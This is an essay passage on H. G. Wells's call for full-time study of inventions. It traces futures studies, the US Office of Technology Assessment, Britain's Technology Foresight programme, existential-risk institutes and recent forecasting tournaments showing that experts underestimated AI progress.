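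But the difference is smaller than it looks. If Edwardian ministers ignored good advice about roads because of what they valued, a professor who studied only motor cars would have missed the main obstacle. Slaughter also turned to particular inventions after he left Swinburne. His works include three papers reassessing the IT revolution, a book on digital surveillance, and a 2017 paper called *Autonomous vehicles – who needs them?*, which is very close to Wells's own example.

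Slaughter had noticed that futures programmes elsewhere were vulnerable to university politics and the whims of deans, so he arranged for his institute to report directly to the Vice-Chancellor. Swinburne University of Technology still closed the institute in 2005, the year after he left, and moved the teaching into its business faculty. The master's programme lasted about 17 years in all. The university now has a unit called the Futures Catalyst, which trains executives, advises the university on its decisions and sells foresight services to outside organisations.

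The field has survived without growing very large. In 1991 the index of a standard American directory of graduate programmes filled nineteen double-column pages and had no heading for futures studies. Tiberius described the number of programmes in 2010 as fairly stable after earlier growth. In the mid-2020s, universities including Houston, Turku in Finland and the Free University of Berlin still offered master's degrees in the subject. Business and education departments now include classes on the future in their ordinary courses, so a precise total would depend on how much of a degree has to be about the future. *When Did It Start?* uses dictionary definitions to conclude that foresight is a field, may be a discipline and is not yet a profession.

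The research has also spread well beyond the study of inventions that Wells asked for. Between July and October 2026, the Journal of Futures Studies listed ten new articles as in press. They include work on retirement, language teaching in Europe and wastewater in Saudi Arabia, and only one has technology in its title.

### Can the future be a discipline?

By February 1975 the question was respectable enough for the Ciba Foundation, a scientific charity in London, to hold a three-day symposium on it. The geneticist C. H. Waddington chaired the symposium. The Foundation's *The Future as an Academic Discipline* (1975) lists the other participants, who included H. Wentworth Eldredge, a sociologist at Dartmouth College who surveyed futures courses; I. F. Klimes of the journal *Futures*; and Lord Ashby, a former Vice-Chancellor of Cambridge who had experience of deciding which subjects a university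 should include.

One reason to make foresight an academic discipline is quality control. Anyone can call themselves a futurist, and Slaughter argued that second-rate futures work is worse than none, because it gives people an excuse to dismiss all of it. A department could train people, keep records of forecasts and discard methods that had failed.

However, the subject has no obvious boundary. Forecasting the effects of the motor car takes some engineering, economics, geography and criminology, and a professor of foresight would probably know less of each than a specialist. *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), by an American commission of scholars, had already explained that the commission's members came from many fields because the study of the future did not belong to any single one. In the same year as the symposium, Eldredge described a possible compromise, which he called the "futurising"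 of regular courses. Engineers and economists would then look ahead for themselves. This is cheaper than a new department, but it leaves foresight to people with other duties, which was what Wells had complained about.

Karl Popper's objection would apply even to a brilliant and well-funded department. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that scientific methods cannot predict what people will come to know. Anyone who could state next year's discovery in full would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

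Wells's air torpedo had no nuclear warhead, which is a good example of Popper's argument, since physicists discovered nuclear fission only six years after the talk. Wells's earlier novel about atomic bombs shows that the argument does not rule out a lucky or inspired guess. But a government would have had no good reason to take that guess more seriously than the prediction of a gyroscopic monorail.

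Wells's defenders usually reply that he wanted professors to think about inventions that already existed, such as the motor car in 1901. Popper would not have objected to that. He said his argument still allowed predictions of what would follow under stated conditions. He was mainly attacking the belief that history as a whole follows discoverable laws, which is much easier to find in Wells's 1902 lecture, where he talks about great forces and a heap of sand, than in the radio talk.

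Ogburn's later work shows that such forecasts are possible. In 1937 he and his colleagues produced a report for the American government on the social implications of new inventions. One of these was the mechanical cotton picker, which had hardly come into use. They warned that it might put huge numbers of southern farm workers out of work, and asked whether these people would move to the cities of the north and west. Over the next three decades millions did, though the machine was only one cause, since war industries drew many people north before it became common.

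The reply has a limit, though, because the consequences of one invention depend on later ones. A professor in 1901 would have been thinking about an expensive, unreliable car, and Henry Ford's moving assembly line, which made cars really cheap, came twelve years later. Wells dealt with this by assuming that cars would become cheap somehow, which was a reasonable bet. The further ahead a professor looks, the more of these bets he has to make, and the more Popper's objection applies.

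Most futurists have responded by giving up prediction in the ordinary sense. The 1967 commission wanted to suggest "alternative futures" for people to choose from. In a review of Bell's textbook published by the Society of Actuaries (1998), Peter Bishop, then head of the Houston programme, explained that futurists set themselves apart from demographers and economists by stressing how far their forecasts depend on circumstances. This is close to the conditional prophecy Wells had described in 1902. It is a sensible answer to Popper, but it can make the work hard to check, since a futurist who offers four different futures will rarely be proved wrong.

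Good foresight can also be hard to check because, as Popper pointed out, a prediction can change the event it predicts. If a professor had warned about road deaths in 1905 and Parliament had acted to prevent them, the professor would have looked like an alarmist. A university would then have struggled to tell its best professor of foresight from its worst, unless it had paid somebody to work out what would have happened without the warning.

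## Forecasting bodies and existential-risk research compared with Wells's proposal

The United States Congress came closer than any university to creating the job Wells had described. In 1972 it set up the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff studied the consequences of technology full time and wrote for legislators who could act on their work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Congress wanted early signs of the probable good and bad effects of new uses of technology, and meant to weigh the office's findings when considering new laws.

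### The office that Congress closed

The office operated from 1974 to 1995 and produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. One of the best known, *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), was about the successor to Wells's air torpedo. The permanent staff brought in outside specialists for each study, so no one person had to be an expert in engineering, economics and criminology. Outside reviewers read the drafts, and a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the work.

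The reports usually set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one. This helped the office keep the trust of both parties, but it also made it easy for Congress to read a report and do nothing, as British ministers had done with the Royal Commission's advice on motor traffic.

Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising a smaller government, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed the following year. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports Senate Republicans' argument that closing it would save money and that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. It adds that critics had raised very similar concerns before the office existed. Cost was probably not the only reason, since the office spent only about $22 million a year. Some Republicans still resented its studies from the 1980s, which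 had cast doubt on President Reagan's planned missile shield.

Congress later seems to have missed having this work done. In the Congressional Research Service report, Sargent (2020) counted 16 technology assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, between 2002 and 2019. That is less than one a year, compared with roughly 35 a year from the old office, although many of the old office's were short papers. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a new science and technology unit at Congress's direction and planned to increase the unit's analysts from 49 to 140.

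A foresight department that works for the people in power is much more likely to influence them than a university professor is. But they can also abolish it when they dislike its findings or want to save money, a danger Wells had not considered.

### Britain's Technology Foresight programme

The British government took up the word "foresight" in the 1990s for a different purpose. Its Technology Foresight programme aimed mainly to identify research that would make the country richer and improve life there, so it focused more on promising inventions than on harmful consequences. Fifteen expert panels did the work and consulted many more people through a Delphi survey, in which experts answer repeated anonymous questionnaires and can see the others' answers before replying again.

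Luke Georghiou, who led the team that ran the survey, defended it in a 1995 letter to Times Higher Education, *Defining the tools for Foresight job*. To avoid relying on the usual government advisers, the organisers first asked experts to name other experts. Almost 1,400 people replied and suggested just under 6,000 names, and more than half of the eventual participants came from this list. Experts returned 2,585 forms in the Delphi survey.

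Ben Gill of the agriculture panel had complained that only 30 or 40 people answered each question and that the survey merely projected past trends forward. Georghiou replied that the average was 57, counting only people who knew the topic reasonably well, and that the questions described possible new developments rather than extrapolating from old ones. He conceded that the timetable was demanding. He wrote that the usual alternative was a "Bunch Of Guys Sat Around A Table", and that few if any such exercises had achieved anything. The Royal Commission of 1906 fits his description of the format fairly well.

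But Georghiou's evidence was about consultation, and he offered little on accuracy. Japan had run five of these surveys since 1971, and he cited a poll in which most participating firms found the exercise useful for planning, though firms can find a forecast useful even if it doesn't come true. His better argument was that wide consultation builds the commitment people need to carry out the results. The panels could not compel anyone to follow their advice, but a researcher or company that had helped write it had some reason to follow it.

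### Wells and human extinction

Existential-risk researchers study threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Both universities employed people whose main job was to think about the dangers of new technology.

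Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace existential-risk research back to novelists and worried scientists. Among them were the physicists who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, whose 1955 manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Most of these people had other work to do, and Wells had complained that the same was true of those who studied inventions.

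In this history, Beard and Torres mention the dying Earth in Wells's *The Time Machine*, the atomic weapons in *The World Set Free*, and two essays from the 1890s, "On Extinction" and "The Extinction of Man". They also follow Wagar in treating *Anticipations* and the 1902 lecture as the beginnings of futures studies. They do not use the 1932 talk in their discussion of Wells. Unless someone finds that the founders of the field cited the talk, there is no basis for saying that it influenced existential-risk researchers, even though they resemble the professors Wells proposed.

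The essays are also about threats from nature, while the talk is about the threat from people's own machines. In "The Extinction of Man", Wells reminded readers that other dominant animals had died out, and suggested that giant crabs, cuttlefish, ants or a new plague might wipe out humanity. Better government would have done little to prevent some of these threats. In the talk, Wells did not say that humanity would die out.

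Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* probably comes closest to Wells's argument. Bostrom imagined a future invention that lets almost anyone destroy a city, and argued that humanity might then survive only with very effective policing and some form of global government. Wells had posed the same choice, between a world state and the stranger's knife, but he thought it a plain conclusion, while Bostrom presented it as a possibility to examine. Bostrom's policing might also need constant surveillance of everybody, whereas Wells had listed the stranger's eyes in our homes among the things to fear.

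Bostrom also warned of "good-story bias", the tendency to take exciting disasters more seriously than dull ones. Beard and Torres apply the warning to speculative fiction, but it also applies to the talk. Wells was a novelist, and his examples in the surviving texts include flying bombs and a fleeing murderer but no ordinary road accidents.

### The critics' case

*Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) argues that supporters of existential-risk research have passed over its connection with eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Many British intellectuals between the wars thought that the "unfit" were having too many children and that civilisation might collapse as a result. One of Harper's examples is Haldane's *Daedalus*, which imagined that growing embryos outside the womb would solve this supposed problem. Harper does not think today's researchers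 are villains, and he calls Torres's claim that Bostrom's philosophy contained the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe "rather hyperbolic". But he worries about a small elite that claims to act for the whole species.

Wells is a worse example than most of Harper's. In the last chapter of *Anticipations* (1901), he wrote that peoples who did not meet the new world's standards of efficiency would "have to go". He later changed his views a good deal, and in 1940 he was campaigning for a declaration of human rights. A warning about nuclear war or engineered disease can be true despite a bad history, but that history gives people a good reason to ask who will decide which future is worth protecting, and Wells had no good answer to that in 1901 or in 1932.

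Harper's other complaint is about who funds the research. He notes that Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune at Skype, co-founded the Cambridge centre and gave generously to the Oxford institute, that Elon Musk gave to the Cambridge centre and sat on its advisory board, and that a foundation run by a founder of Facebook pledged more than $15 million to Oxford. Some of these donors also invest in the technologies that the researchers study. Private money allowed the work to begin when few governments were interested, but it might make researchers less frank about their donors' technologies, just as a professor of foresight who depended on Henry Ford might have found it hard to be frank about cars.

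The money did not make Oxford's institute secure either. By the institute's account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it in 2020 from raising funds or hiring, and closed it in April 2024. Swinburne had treated its foresight institute in much the same way. The Cambridge centre has lasted longer, and in 2023 it became part of the university's new Institute for Technology and Humanity.

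### Checking the forecasters

Existential-risk research is unusually hard to check because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Researchers can at least test whether the people making such forecasts answer easier forecasting questions accurately.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known work on expert forecasting in the 1980s. He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005. On average the experts did little better than chance, and simple rules, such as assuming the current trend would continue, were more accurate. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything by one big idea. Wells would have been in the weaker group, because by 1932 he was offering a world state as the answer to most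 problems.

Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. An American intelligence agency held a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as evidence that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that do substantially better than a baseline. Tetlock's team called the best performers "superforecasters". Scoring gives a university one way to tell a good professor of foresight from a bad one, but most of the tournament's questions were resolved within about a year, and Wells was looking as much as fifty years ahead.

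The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to connect the two. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and answered many shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with money for accurate forecasts and reasons that helped others.

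The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups were furthest apart on artificial intelligence and closest on nuclear war.

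Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The experts may also have been an unusual group. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts, against 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously.

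The estimates may depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought that the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less. Even so, anyone planning to spend public money on the basis of a 1 per cent risk would want to know how much the wording had affected that figure.

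### How the short-term forecasts turned out

In 2025 the organisers scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that already had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
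|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts look better here, but they did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. The experts seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for artificial intelligence but less accurate for hydrogen.

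The two groups were about equally accurate over all the scored questions. Neither did better than assuming that nothing would change or that the present trend would continue. The median forecast of all participants was much better than a typical individual's, and may have beaten the assumption of no change. Wells had given up projecting trends after it misled him about London, but the method is hard to improve on for forecasts over two or three years.

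The most important result for existential risk was that people who had done well on the short-term questions did not hold noticeably different views about disasters by 2100 from people who had done badly. The scores therefore do not yet show whether 6 per cent or 1 per cent is closer to the truth. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030.

### Newer results from 2026

Forecasters have continued to underestimate artificial intelligence. In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems worth a million dollars each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2027, and 20 per cent by 2030. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Williams (2026)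 reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge then proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November with the AI model Claude.

An event given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise does not refute the forecast. But the errors are mostly in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began in April. Superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert three and a half hours. A model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

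In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts were somewhat closer. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts held up fairly well if one allowed six to eighteen months for what they promised in six. This complicates Wells's proposal to have somebody study inventions from outside, because the people who build a machine may have the best idea of how fast it will improve. They may also have the most to gain from predicting that it will improve quickly.

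Machines can now do some of the forecasting too, so Wells's whole-time job may soon cost much less than a professor's salary. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by so little that the difference could easily be chance, though four of the professionals still beat every individual program. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own test. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024.

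Most of these questions are about what a technology will be able to do, whereas Wells wanted to know what it would do to society. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that his question is harder to answer. Its 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, were close on several technical tests. On a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, for example, their median forecast was 40 per cent and the best AI scored 40.7 per cent. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenues of $16 billion by the end of the year, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share.

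Epoch AI attributes this partly to forecasters having much better data on test scores than on social effects, and it recommends collecting more data on social effects. Anyone forecasting the effects of the motor car before Britain kept national accident figures would have had the same problem.
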